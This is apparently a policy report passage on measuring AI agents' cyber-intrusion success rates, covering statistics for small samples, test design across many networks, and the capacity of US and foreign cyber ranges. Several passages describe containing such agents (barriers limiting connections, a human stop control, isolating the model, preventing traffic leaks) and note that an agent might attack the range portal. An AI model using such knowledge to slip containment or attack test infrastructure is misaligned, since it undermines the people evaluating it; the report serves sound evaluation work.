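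The formula for confidence intervals in many textbooks fails with small samples. For 12 successes in 12 runs, it gives an interval from 100 to 100 per cent, which wrongly implies that the true success rate is certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested several methods on simulated evaluations with known success rates. Even with 100 results, the textbook formula's 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian method. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chose Wilson for pass-or-fail results after tests on artificial and real evaluation data.

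The Wilson interval runs between these two limits:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of successful runs, *n* is the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For 6 successes in 10 runs, the interval is 57 per cent plus or minus 26 percentage points.

The exact method, also called Clopper-Pearson, rules out true rates that would make the observed result very unlikely. An agent with a success rate of *p* wins all 12 runs with probability *p*¹². This probability is 2.5 per cent when *p* is about 73.5 per cent, which is therefore the lower limit. The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95 per cent of the time but is usually wider than it needs to be. The extra width may be worth accepting when a government bases a decision on the result.

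The first four rows of the table use AISI's results on The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy.

| Result | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 (GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones; Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower) | 11–60% | 7–65% |
| 6 of 10 (Mythos Preview on The Last Ones) | 31–83% | 26–88% |
| 11 of 11 (GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy) | 74–100% | 72–100% |
| 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy) | 76–100% | 74–100% |
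| 0 of 29 (hypothetical) | 0–12% | 0–12% |

The intervals for 3 and 6 successes overlap widely, but this does not prove that the two agents are equally good. Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method compares the agents directly. If all success rates are assumed to be equally likely before the trials, the agent with 6 successes has about a 90 per cent probability of being better. A tester could use that result to decide which agent to study next, but should run more trials before announcing that one is more dangerous.

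When an agent fails all *n* runs, a shortcut gives an upper limit on its success rate. An agent with a success rate of *p* fails every run with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting this to 5 per cent gives a limit of about 3/*n*, or 1 per cent for 300 failures. The office test plan's limit of 10 per cent for 29 failures comes from the same calculation. The table gives 12 per cent for those 29 failures because its intervals leave a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end, while the shortcut puts the whole 5 per cent at one end. A report should state which method it uses.

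"It failed every time" means little without the number of attempts. Three failures in three attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 63 per cent, and twelve in twelve with a rate of up to 22 per cent.

Invalid runs affect the limits too. Leaving out GPT-6 Astra's interrupted twelfth run on Zero Energy gives an exact lower limit of 72 per cent, while counting it as a failure gives 62 per cent. Leaving it out is reasonable here, but a tester should write down the rule for invalid runs before the first run.

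When runs are expensive, it helps to measure partial progress, because a few attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Even five successes in five attempts would give a 95 per cent Wilson interval with a lower limit of only 57 per cent. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses data from five independent attempts at The Last Ones and groups its 32 steps into nine milestones. These milestones can separate two agents that fail all five attempts but stop at very different stages.

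### Why one network is not enough

All the intervals above apply to one network. Suppose an agent always breaks into office networks that keep passwords in shared files and never into others, and that half of all office networks do this. A tester who builds one network will see either 100 successes in 100 runs or none. Either result gives a very narrow interval far from the agent's average success rate of 50 per cent. More runs on the same network would narrow the interval further without moving it closer to that average.

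AISI's results may reflect such differences, since Mythos Preview did better on The Last Ones than on Cooling Tower, though chance could explain the gap. When AISI estimated the speed of progress from its short tasks, it resampled both the tasks and the runs so that its uncertainty estimate would account for variation in both. However, only six of these tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

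For grouped results, Bowyer and colleagues use a model in which each group has its own success rate, scattered around an overall average. In an intrusion test, each network is a group, and a smaller value of the parameter *d* means the networks differ more. They found that intervals which ignored the grouping were too narrow. Only their Bayesian method for grouped data gave reliable intervals at every sample size they tried.

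A tester can use the same model to divide a fixed budget between networks and runs. If one network costs *C* and one run costs *c*, the estimate of the average is most precise with about √(*d* × *C*/*c*) runs on each network. Suppose a tester has $100,000 and can adapt an existing office design into a new network, with different accounts, documents and weaknesses, for $5,000. Each run costs $168, the median Zorz reported for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. If networks differ greatly (*d* = 1), the formula gives five or six runs per network.

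| Networks | Runs on each | Total runs | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 565 | 565 | 35 points |
| 5 | 89 | 445 | 16 points |
| 10 | 29 | 290 | 11 points |
| 17 | 5 | 85 | 9 points |
| 19 | 1 | 19 | 11 points |

The typical error is the standard error for an agent whose true average is 50 per cent. Seventeen networks with 85 runs give a much better estimate than one network with 565 runs. The exact split between networks and runs matters little as long as the tester avoids the extremes.

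The best number of runs per network depends on the costs. If every new network needed $200,000 of specialist work, the formula would give about 35 runs on each, and few testers could afford many networks. The tester has to guess *d* at first, but can correct it after a pilot with a few runs on four or five networks.

The networks must differ in ways that matter to an intruder, so 17 copies of one network with different employee names count as only one. Ideally, the tester would define a class, such as public offices with 20 to 50 computers, survey real examples and draw the designs at random. If one engineer designs all 17 networks, they will probably reflect that engineer's habits.

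Failures need the same care. If an agent fails in 29 runs on each of ten networks, the tester has 290 failures. The shortcut then seems to support a success rate below about 1 per cent, but that limit holds only for those ten networks. The agent could still be able to break into 26 per cent of such offices, even if 29 runs are always enough to show whether it can break into a given network.

### What repeated runs leave out

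Supporters of exercises can reply that a precise answer to a narrow question has limited use. The Zero Energy runs, for example, had no security team that might have noticed the agent. An automated defender can fill part of this gap, but it doesn't reproduce human fatigue, arguments with managers or hesitation over shutting down a hospital's booking system.

*Locked Shields 2026* (Carson, 2026) describes these pressures. Carson works for a security company, observed the exercise and had defended in earlier ones. The teams inherit unfamiliar systems and never have enough time, so they have to choose between patching a weakness, restoring a service and informing their leaders. Carson argues that defence fails more often through a lack of clarity than a lack of tools. This is one company observer's view, but the three teams with similar totals also show that defenders can do harm while trying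 to stop an attack. An agent might benefit from this harm, and a test on an undefended network would not reveal that.

Blue teams in an exercise also surprise the attacker by changing passwords, closing connections and disconnecting machines in ways that no scenario designer planned. An agent that relies on a stolen password has to notice when the password stops working and find another way. Repeated runs on a fixed network test this only if someone programs the changes in advance.

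Defenders in an exercise know that an attack is coming and look for it, so they may catch an agent that an ordinary office would miss. But they also face hundreds of other attacks at the same time, so they may overlook an agent that would stand out on a quiet network. The tester cannot assume that these two effects cancel out.

All blue teams in Locked Shields start with the same network layout, which would suit an AI test unusually well. Organisers of a similar exercise with 16 blue teams could randomly choose eight to face an AI agent and have human attackers take on the other eight, with the same objective, such as reaching a file server. The blue teams would not know which attacker they faced. One event would then produce 16 comparable attempts, each against a different group of defenders.

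The comparison would still be rough, because teams might warn each other and eight successes for the agent against four for the humans could be due to chance. But it would give much better evidence about the agent than the final ranking does.

### A sequence that uses both

Repeated runs should come first, because they are cheap to run and show whether the agent is good enough to justify taking up live defenders' time. Testers can then use a one-off exercise to look for behaviour that the runs could not reveal, and do further runs to check whether that behaviour recurs.

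| Stage | Set-up | What the tester may claim |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 29 runs without defenders | The success rate on this network within the stated limits, with an interval |
| Many networks | 5 runs on each of 17 networks from one class | The average rate for the class and how much it varies |
| Fixed defender | The same networks and runs, with one unchanged automated defender | How far this defender lowers the rate |
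| Exercise | One event against live teams | What the agent and the defenders did, but no general success rate |
| Replay | 29 runs on a scenario rebuilt from the exercise | How often the agent repeats what it did |

If the networks are ready in advance, the first three stages could fit into the 30 days of early access that the American framework allows. The exercise almost certainly could not, because its date is set long beforehand. It would usually take place after a model's release, too late to help a government prepare for that release, though it could still inform advice to defenders.

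The exercise also needs stricter containment than a sealed range. Locked Shields teams join remotely from their own countries, so traffic constantly crosses the boundary and an unexpected packet doesn't stand out. The agent would need a separate barrier that allows connections only to its assigned targets, and a person who can stop it immediately. The organisers should also record every hint or password that someone gives the agent, since success with help is weaker evidence of the agent's own ability.

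If all eight opposing teams failed to notice an agent, the tester could report that result but could not call the agent undetectable. By the exact method, the detection rate could still be as high as 37 per cent, even if the eight teams were a fair sample of real defenders.

To replay part of an exercise, engineers can rebuild the network as it stood when the agent did something new and program the defenders' recorded actions to happen at the same times. The replay is faithful only until the agent departs from what it did in the exercise, because recorded defenders cannot respond. Engineers can therefore learn whether the agent finds the same opening again, but not whether a live team would have closed it.

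## Getting time and staff on US defence ranges

US cyber forces train on the Persistent Cyber Training Environment (PCTE), which hosted the Cyber Flag exercise. An AI tester who cannot get time on the National Cyber Range might try PCTE instead, although the Pentagon built it for training. In public, officials complain more about a lack of specialists and realistic networks than about a lack of servers, and AI tests would need those specialists and networks too.

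### Why Cyber Command needed PCTE

Cyber Command's first 133 teams reached full operational capability in May 2018, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. DefenseScoop's *Cybercom’s training platform adding more complexity for realistic scenarios* explains that cyber teams had no central place to train together, as soldiers did for land battles at the National Training Center in Fort Irwin. Congress ordered a remedy in the defence act for fiscal year 2016, and the Army manages the resulting training platform for Cyber Command. Cyber Command says the first version that met the need arrived in the summer of 2020.

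Army Contracting Command's *Automated, Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Enabled Help Desk* (2025), a notice to companies, describes the two parts of PCTE. The *control plane* runs the approved services, such as the training portal, chat and help desk. The *event plane* holds the practice networks, and nothing on it can reach the internet.

Users log in through a web browser, over the ordinary internet or a classified network. For a large event, they request accounts and computing resources through the help desk's ticket system. Once staff approve the request, the control plane assigns servers in the event plane. Software then creates the virtual machines and a separate virtual network for each range. Users may then add vulnerable systems and malicious software as they like. The typical wait between a request and an event does not appear to be public.

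A feature called Rapid Range lets users lay out a network by dragging its parts around a screen. This saves time on connecting the machines, but not on creating the documents and accounts inside them.

The platform operates at three classification levels: unclassified, Secret/Releasable and Top Secret. Secret/Releasable covers secrets that the United States may share with certain partners. An AI test on a fictional civilian office could use the unclassified level, which would avoid most of the secrecy, but the test would still have to compete for time on the platform.

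### The budget and the planned AI features

*Cyberspace Operations Forces and Force Support* (U.S. Army, 2019) puts PCTE's development budget at $52 million to $56 million a year for fiscal years 2018 to 2020. By 2024 the money was in Cyber Command's own budget, and the command requested $158.3 million for fiscal 2025. *CYBERCOM Activities* (U.S. Cyber Command, 2024) divides that request into about $94 million for software to plan and run events, $52 million for infrastructure and connections, $2 million for testing the platform, and $10 million under a heading that includes realistic scenarios. The command planned to spend that $10 million mainly on linking PCTE to its other systems. Units also build scenarios themselves, so the $10 million understates the total effort that goes into them.

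Congress provided $149.1 million for 2025, and the request for 2026 fell to $125.0 million, according to HigherGov's *Cyber Training Environment (CTE)*. These sums cover development but only part of the cost of running the platform. In March 2026 the Army ordered up to four years of operations and maintenance from Cole Engineering Services for at most $62.4 million. HigherGov estimates that the work employs 72 people full time, or roughly $217,000 per person per year.

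For 2026, Cyber Command planned to use automation and AI for the help desk, for generating ranges quickly, for imitating users and their traffic, and for the opposing force. In all four, AI would do work that range staff or exercise players do now. None of these uses is a test of an AI agent, although an automated opposing force comes close because it has to attack a network by itself.

DISA, a US defence agency, has also moved to buy RangeGPT, an AI tool for designing ranges, for use at Fort Meade, Maryland, where Cyber Command has its headquarters. Govly's *Sole Source Procurement for Circadence RangeGPT and Range Conductor Cyber Range Software* (2026) does not link the purchase to PCTE.

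A simulated internet that the Army asked companies about in June 2026 would be more useful to an AI tester. Govly's *RFI for Simulated Internet Capability Software for Army Cyber Training Environment* (2026) lists automatic reset and sanitization between exercises, and new environments on demand for simultaneous exercises. The Army also asked whether a product could use real internet addresses without leaking traffic to the real internet. The 2026 incidents with AI agents show that preventing such leaks is necessary. The notice only requested information, so these features may be years away.

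### What auditors and testers found missing

Cyber Command's teams are known as the Cyber Mission Force. GAO concluded in 2019 that the Pentagon had moved from building trained teams to keeping them trained, but had not taken key steps to do so. Its eight recommendations included independent assessors for the training. Congress ordered a technical evaluation of Cyber Command's main systems in the defence act for fiscal 2020, with extra attention to PCTE and two others, according to the Defense Science Board's *Future Cyber Warfighting Capabilities of the Department of Defense* (2024).

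In *Test and Evaluation Resources* for fiscal 2025, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) calls for more investment in networks that represent real targets, in stand-ins for enemy threats and in imitating opposing forces, so that testers can try out attack tools realistically. It also wants ranges that can generate scenarios as well as harmless and malicious traffic. DOT&E does not say how many networks are missing, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gap is.

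The office also wants more trained testers, fully staffed red teams, and experts in AI-based attack and defence. The Pentagon had recently cut its testing workforce, and DOT&E plans to study which kinds of expertise are now lacking.

PCTE is one of six parts of the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, the set of systems that Cyber Command uses to rehearse and carry out operations. Nobody ran an operational test of the whole set in fiscal 2025, and DOT&E's *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)* reports that there was too little data for even a preliminary judgement of its effectiveness. PCTE itself had regular operational tests that year, but a tester who needs it to exchange data with Cyber Command's other systems has no official evidence that the combination works.

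GAO's *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025) counted 60,763 military and civilian personnel in 434 organisations that conduct cyber operations, plus 9,501 contractors. Many of the 60,763 run and maintain ordinary military networks, and the total does not show how many could check an AI test. GAO had to collect the figures by questionnaire and direct contact because the Pentagon had no ready way to identify the organisations and their staff. One organisation had filled 9 of its 27 posts, and another had 92 people for 34 posts.

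The commander of Cyber Command similarly told senators in June 2026 that the cyber teams meet readiness standards but are "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment" (Rudd, 2026, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*). The command is planning an advanced training centre in response.

The main change since 2018 is that the teams now have a shared place to train, PCTE, whose yearly development budget has more than doubled. Demand has also grown. At a forum for PCTE users, a Cyber Command official said that requests for access came in every day from other parts of the military, according to DefenseScoop. Halldale's *Showing the US Military Simulation and Training Community the Money* reports that the 2026 budget moves PCTE to a stage where it also supports staff outside the main cyber operations forces.

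### Four bottlenecks

*Hardware* is a minor problem for the target networks. In the office budget worked out earlier, one large server holds four copies of the network. The AI model is harder to accommodate, because in August 2025 PCTE had no connection to commercial clouds and no graphics processors, the chips that run large AI models. The Army had the same problem when it wanted an AI chatbot for its help desk. It told companies that the chatbot had to work on a closed network and that the platform had no such chips, although it could adjust this if necessary.

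*Scenarios* would be in shorter supply. PCTE is designed to let the armed services share training material, whereas an AI tester needs several networks that few people have seen. Existing training scenarios could be used for practice runs, but the scored runs would need new ones, and DOT&E already considers target networks too scarce.

*Specialist staff* are needed mostly before and after the runs. Skilled attackers must first confirm that each network has a way in, and analysts must later work out how an agent succeeded or where it got stuck. DOT&E wants more of both. Routine support is also limited. Users have sent the PCTE help desk more than 54,000 tickets since the programme began, and the Army calls the system labour-intensive and limited by the number and skills of its staff.

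*Accreditation* here means security approval, not the Navy's decision on whether a range is a good enough copy of a real system. The event plane has no accreditation, which is acceptable because nothing on it can get out. This suits an agent that brings hacking tools, but a link to a model in the developer's data centre would break the isolation. Running the model on a server inside the event plane would preserve the isolation, but would put the model in the part of PCTE where users may run malicious software. A server in the control plane would protect the model better, but both the server and an opening between the two planes would need approval.

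An ordinary training event avoids most of these difficulties because the trainees are people who log in through the portal, so no model has to run inside the range. A tester could try the same route by giving the agent a trainee's account and letting it work through the browser, while the model stays outside. But staff would have to approve a user that is not a person, and the agent might attack the portal.

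### A booking for 144 runs

Suppose a government wants to compare 3 models on 4 networks, with 12 runs for each combination because an agent's results vary. The test then needs 3 × 4 × 12 = 144 runs. If a run takes one day and staff need half a day to reset the network, each run occupies a test bed for 1.5 days, and the whole test needs 216 test-bed days. Four test beds running in parallel would take 54 days.

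The booking lasts about *N*(*t* + *r*)/*B* days, where *N* is the number of runs, *t* the length of a run, *r* the time for a reset and *B* the number of copies running at once. The table compares half-day resets with ten-minute automated ones.

| Copies running at once | Half-day reset | Ten-minute reset |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54 days | 36 days |
| 8 | 27 days | 18 days |
| 12 | 18 days | 12 days |

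Automating the reset cuts the total time by a third, and doubling the number of copies cuts it by half. To finish within the 30 days of early access in the American framework, the tester needs eight copies if each reset takes half a day, but only five if resets are automated. The extra copies do not require extra test beds if one test bed can hold several copies. Twelve copies of the office network would fill three of the servers in the earlier budget.

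The 54-day figure also depends on someone being able to start a reset at any hour. If staff work from nine to five on weekdays and a reset takes four hours of their time, the reset after a run that ends on Saturday evening has to wait until Monday. Each test bed then completes four runs a week, and the test takes 63 days even though each reset requires less work. Automation therefore helps partly because it can reset test beds outside working hours.

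Weak models can take longer to test than strong ones, because a successful run stops at the goal while a failing one may continue to the time limit. If two models finish each run in a day but the third always fails after 72 hours, the four test beds with half-day resets are busy for 78 days instead of 54. A tester could end a run early when the agent looks stuck, but would need a rule for this in the plan, since the agent may still find a way in.

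Long bookings also conflict with the training calendar. A 54-day test that started on 1 June 2026 would have ended on 24 July, in the second week of Cyber Flag. With twelve copies and automated resets, it would have finished by mid-June. AI runs could take place at night, when trainees are away, but six in the evening to eight in the morning is only 14 hours, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. A weekend gives 62 hours, which is long enough for most such runs to finish, but each copy could fit only one or two.

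As machines get faster, analysts eventually become the bottleneck. If a person needs two hours to check the record of each run, 144 runs take 288 hours, or 36 working days for one analyst. With four test beds and half-day resets, the analyst can roughly keep up. With twelve copies and automated resets, the runs end after 12 days, but the analyst needs five more weeks to finish checking them. Software could sort the records first, but a person should still read every success and a sample of the failures.

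The booking depends on the mix of models, networks and runs, but the tester should always alternate the models on each test bed instead of finishing one before starting the next. Otherwise, a fault that develops in the second month would affect only the last model tested and make it look worse than the others.

### Reserved defence capacity or a separate facility

One argument for reserving capacity on defence ranges is that General Rudd both commands Cyber Command and directs the NSA, and the 2026 executive order has the NSA director decide which models count as covered frontier models. Rudd could therefore give AI tests priority on PCTE, but he would also be accountable for the training they displaced.

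The armed forces will also need such tests for themselves. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that an Army task force has "mapped out" an entire team of AI agents to protect networks. Before relying on these agents on a real network, the Army should test them against a skilled attacker, and an AI agent from an intrusion test could act as that attacker. The same test beds and scenarios would then work for testing both attack and defence.

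Money for this may be available. Cyber Command's request for its main AI programme rose from $5 million in fiscal 2026 to $138 million in 2027, although Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the command expects it to fall to $47 million by 2030. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget* (2026) requests $234.7 million for JMETC, the programme that links the test ranges, compared with $192.3 million in 2025 and $439.7 million in 2026, of which $250 million came from a separate law. It is unclear from these figures how much would pay for range time.

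Permanently reserving capacity would waste much of it, though. Suppose a government tests six new models a year, each with 12 runs on 4 networks. With automated resets, four test beds would be busy for 72 days and idle for the other 80 per cent of the year. Developers decide when to release models, so the range could not easily plan training around the tests. Each day a team spends on an AI test also takes time from a force its commander already considers too small. A commentary in DefenseScoop, *Pentagon cyber reform effort stumbles out the gate* (2026), argues that the 2027 request funds only a small fraction of what the Pentagon said it needed to fix the shortfalls in its cyber capabilities.

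A separate facility costs little to leave idle if it consists of a few servers, and its managers can choose a secure link to the models from the start. AISI's tests show that this works without a military range. Staff are the main expense. At the rate estimated for the PCTE contract, six people would cost about $1.3 million a year. A new facility would add test beds without adding experienced attackers, so the government would have to recruit from the same small labour market, where GAO notes that the Pentagon already faces growing competition from companies for cyber talent.

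A small separate facility with its own engineers would probably be better for tests on civilian networks. It could borrow red-team members from the military for a few weeks a year to check new scenarios. Between tests of different models, its staff could prepare networks and improve their tools, so they would have work even when the servers were idle. Defence ranges should take the tests that depend on classified networks or military equipment, which would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. For those tests, priority on a limited number of days would work better than a permanent reservation, provided the agreement covers the specialists as well as the machines.

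## National cyber ranges outside the United States

A government that cannot pay for a separate AI testing facility may still have a national cyber range. The Swedish range CRATE probably comes closest to what an AI tester needs, because researchers have used it to run hundreds of automated attacks, each starting from a saved state of the network. In 2026 they also published a test of AI defenders on CRATE. Ranges in other countries offer more hardware or open software.

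### Ranges for exercises, training and hire

The Estonian defence ministry founded CR14 in Tallinn in 2021 as a state-owned foundation. It serves public and private partners in Estonia and abroad. Besides Locked Shields, it hosts NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise. Fiorenza reports in *NATO practises collective cyber defence during Cyber Coalition 2025* that CR14 is accredited for material up to NATO Secret. Only about 200 of the more than 1,300 people in that exercise were in Tallinn, so CR14's staff have plenty of experience with remote users.

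For Locked Shields in 2023, CR14 ran 5,500 virtual servers on VMware software with 15,700 processor cores and 30 terabytes of memory, according to a presentation published by the Swedish internet company Netnod (2023). That much memory would hold almost 200 copies of the 30-host office network from the earlier budget. But this equipment was for one large event, and a tester cannot assume that it is available for the rest of the year.

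StarBED is a large collection of physical servers that belongs to NICT, Japan's national research institute for communications technology. According to NICT, it opened in 2002 as a general-purpose internet simulator with 512 PCs. Staff of public bodies and infrastructure companies use it in a training programme called CYDER, where they learn to find infected machines and use logs to trace an intruder's path. *実践的サイバー防御演習* ("Practical Cyber Defence Exercise"), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes 150 servers that imitate the network of an organisation with several thousand people. The attacks use real malware.

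CYDER's instructors used to build each exercise by hand. In 2018, NICT introduced CYDERANGE, a system that generates a scenario and network to suit the trainees, and planned to use it for more than 100 exercises a year (NICT (2018)). Someone who needs 17 different networks for testing AI would want a similar system. However, teaching incident response mainly requires convincing traces of an attack, so a network built for that purpose may lack the route that an AI agent would need to find and use by itself.

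In Finland, Jamk University of Applied Sciences runs the Realistic Global Cyber Environment (RGCE). Magnusson's *Cyber Threat Emulation* (2023) describes it as a mix of virtual machines, physical devices and industry-specific systems, with centrally controlled simulated internet users. The university's cybersecurity centre also organises national exercises, including one in September 2023 with more than 200 participants from nearly 20 organisations (Jamk University of Applied Sciences, *National cyber exercise tests the skills of security authorities*, 2023).

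The Swedish research institute RISE has a range where outside customers can have products tested or certified. RISE's *Cyber range strengthens Swedish cybersecurity competence* suggests that an AI could control a copy of a self-driving system inside the range before anyone tries it on the road. This is only an idea, and it concerns safe driving rather than intrusion.

### How CRATE builds a network and repeats an attack

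The Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) has used its cyber range, CRATE, for exercises and technical tests since 2008. An engineer describes the machines in JSON, a common text format for structured data (*ARCeR* (2025)). Scripts then create the virtual machines, set up the Windows domain, make user accounts from lists of names, and install and configure the software. After any manual changes, the engineer takes a snapshot of every machine, which can be restored later with both the automated setup and the manual changes intact.

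FOI also has its own attack software, Lore, which selects from roughly 6,000 techniques. Fixed rules determine which techniques are possible at a given moment, and trained models are used to select which to try first. Lore is not based on a language model.

Holm and Helgeson, in *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, compared Lore with three publicly available tools in November and December 2024. They used a network of 56 machines in eight segments and made four copies of it, so that all four tools could run at once. Each test followed the same steps:

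1. The researchers restored every machine from its snapshot, rebooted the machines that the attack tool ran on, and checked that everything worked.
2. They gave the tool a foothold on one workstation, with either an ordinary or an administrator's account, on Windows or Linux.
3. The tool ran for six hours without human help.
4. The researchers collected the alarms and compared the tool's findings with CRATE's own record of the network.

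The table shows averages over 283 tests, which took almost 1,700 hours in total.

| Tool | Machines found (of 56) | Machines taken (of 55) | Serious alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lore | 56 | 53 | 9,983 |
| Caldera | 15 | 4 | 8,604 |
| Infection Monkey | 13 | 0 | 8,736 |
| Deep Exploit | 0 | 0 | 9,718 |

Lore's lead is partly due to test conditions that favored it. Holm and Helgeson work for the agency that developed Lore, and they acknowledge that the network resembled ones Lore had attacked before. They also mostly did not adapt Caldera to their needs, as its users normally do. The network had no antivirus software, and some of its Linux machines had flaws with ready-made exploits.

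The alarm counts are relevant to measuring stealth. Deep Exploit took over no machines but set off almost as many alarms as Lore, so the number of alarms is a poor indicator of how far an attacker got.

Other researchers can replay Lore's attacks even though its code is secret, because it logs every action and uses only publicly available attack techniques. Replaying the attacks of real hacking groups is harder. Magnusson tried this on CRATE and could usually find a suitable attack module when a public report named a specific software flaw, but struggled to reproduce the groups' techniques.

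Holm and Helgeson left out tools based on language models because these still needed a human operator. That reason no longer holds, given AISI's results on Zero Energy. FOI is now adding language models to Lore for tasks without a general solution, such as finding a flaw in a company's in-house script, but it does not appear to have published results.

### AI defenders on CRATE

The most detailed public test of AI on a national range outside the United States is about defence. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained software defenders in a simulation by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. They then moved the defenders to a CRATE network of 37 machines that imitated a military maintenance system, and Lore attacked the network for two hours at a time.

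Every 30 seconds, the defender could shut down a machine, cut it off from other parts of the network or do nothing. The defender collected penalty points for machines that Lore controlled and for machines that it had made unavailable. Nyberg and colleagues tested two AI defenders, one trained with perfect alarms and one trained with 1 per cent false and missed alarms. They compared these with a simple rule that reacted to every alarm, no defence, and five people experienced in log analysis.

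The table gives the average penalties with simulated office workers on the network. A lower number is better.

| Defender | Lore heads for the payroll server | Lore explores widely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Simple rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| AI trained with perfect alarms | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| AI trained with faulty alarms | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

The AI trained with faulty alarms did better than the simple rule, but when Lore headed straight for the payroll server, the AI's penalty was twice that of doing nothing. The other AI was good at stopping Lore. When Lore explored widely, the other AI reduced the penalty for captured machines from 10,875 to 1,815, but its own shutdowns added 12,456. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how much an organisation minds losing a service. Each human average comes from only two or three people, though the gap between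 the humans and the AI is large.

Across the whole experiment, the researchers used 134 runs. Their list of mistakes may be as useful to an AI tester as the scores:

- Lore broke down for a number of runs, and the researchers thought that the defenders were blocking it. They noticed the fault only when they compared the results with runs that had no defender. From then on, the first run of each day had no defender, to confirm that the attack still worked.
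- Simulated users switched machines back on after the defender had shut them down.
- Cutting a machine off from the network also stopped its alarms, so the defender could no longer see what happened there.
- The machine where Lore started had no monitoring software during the entire evaluation, and nobody noticed.

An outside program can work with a closed range through a remote connection. According to *Automated Cyber Attack & Defense Logs from ADS-24/Crate*, the defender programs ran on a laptop connected to CRATE through a VPN, an encrypted link. A filtered relay to an AI model could use a similar link with much tighter limits.

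The researchers scheduled eight two-hour runs a day, with an hour between them to restore the network and let it settle. This schedule allowed 320 runs over the 40 days of data collection, but they used only 134. The reasons for the difference are unclear, but a tester should book time for faults and repeats.

### KYPO's reusable scenario files

Masaryk University in the Czech Republic has developed the KYPO platform since 2013, and the European research project CONCORDIA released it as open-source software in 2020. KYPO runs on OpenStack, a free system for managing a private cloud. Anyone with suitable servers can install KYPO, so testers do not need to get the university's permission or book time there.

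A KYPO scenario is a folder of text files called a sandbox definition. One file, topology.yml, describes the network, and the engineer fills it in roughly this order (Masaryk University):

1. List the *hosts*, such as desktops and servers. Each starts from a ready-made disk image.
2. List the *routers* and *networks*.
3. Write the *mappings*, which state which host or router belongs to which network.
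4. Put similar machines into *groups*, so that one set of instructions can configure them all.

Ansible, a widely used configuration tool, then installs services on the machines using a separate set of files. For the office test plan, the topology file would define the 22 desktops and the account server, and the Ansible files would add the accounts, documents and planted weaknesses. An engineer could make a second office by changing only the topology file or only the Ansible files.

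The example topology in Masaryk University's *KYPO Cyber Range Platform Topology Definition* (2020) has two hosts, two routers and two networks. One host is hidden from the trainees' map, and trainees cannot connect directly to one of the networks. Someone testing an AI agent could use these settings to hide the target, but it would be simpler not to give the agent the map.

The same files work with Cyber Sandbox Creator, a program that builds a small network on an ordinary desktop computer (*Scalable Learning Environments for Teaching Cybersecurity Hands-on* (2021)). An engineer can therefore develop a scenario on one computer before moving it to a cluster, and an outside reviewer can rebuild it without a range. The disk images differ slightly between the two systems, so a short trial should confirm that the planted weaknesses work on both.

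KYPO's published examples are suitable only for practice runs, because a model may have seen them in training. The platform needs specialist staff and a lot of hardware (*CTF as a Service*, 2026). It also focuses on office systems, so testers of industrial networks would have to add the controllers themselves (*A Modular Cyber Range Platform for Smart Energy Systems*, 2026). Active development has ended, and Masaryk University's *KYPO Cyber Range Platform* directs users to a compatible successor, the CyberRangeCZ Platform, which new projects should probably use instead.

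KYPO may also provide a human baseline. *Student Assessment in Cybersecurity Training Automated by Pattern Mining and Clustering* (2023) analyses data from trainees who practised attacks on the platform. An AI agent could attempt the same exercises, though outperforming trainees would not demonstrate expert-level skill.

### AI projects without published results

Masaryk University and the Czech Technical University in Prague have worked on AI-Dojo, a platform for AI attackers and defenders, with funding from the Czech interior ministry. According to Stratosphere Laboratory's *AI-Dojo Project*, the same agent can play in a simulation or against real hosts and containers, and interacts with both in the same way. People can also join as attackers or defenders. The software is available, but it is unclear whether any of these tests have run on KYPO.

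The evidence from Estonia comes from company announcements. CR14 coordinates CITADEL Range, a €60 million project of the European Defence Fund. CybExer (2026), an Estonian company, announced in July that it leads the AI part of the project and promised AI-driven scenarios and tools for training. CybExer is also working with CR14 and the Swiss Cyber-Defence Campus on a system that combines AI with offensive tools, because realistic human red teams are hard to provide at scale. Neither announcement includes a test design or a success rate.

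### Comparing the ranges for an outside tester

| Range | Owner | Technology and scale | Main use | Access | Open material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR14, Estonia | State foundation | VMware; 5,500 virtual servers in 2023 | Military exercises, training and testing | Domestic and foreign partners | Event figures |
| CRATE, Sweden | Defence research agency | Virtual machines with snapshots; 224 in one experiment | Exercises and research | Through FOI | Attack logs and some software; Lore is closed |
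| RGCE, Finland | Jamk University | Virtual and physical devices | Exercises, research and development | Through the university | Exercise reports |
| KYPO, Czech Republic | Masaryk University | OpenStack; size depends on the user's servers | Teaching and research | Anyone can install it | Full code and examples |
| StarBED and CYDER, Japan | NICT | Physical servers; 150 for CYDER | Network research and public-sector training | CYDER through NICT | Programme descriptions |
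| RISE range, Sweden | State research institute | Not specified | Product tests and training | Outside customers | Service descriptions |

None of these operators appears to have published a policy on foreign AI models. CR14 and RISE accept outside customers, but they may not let a customer's agent exchange messages with an American data centre. CR14's NATO accreditation would help with a test on a classified network, but a commercial model would need its own approval. A foreign model would be easiest to use with KYPO, because the tester can own the servers and decide what to connect.

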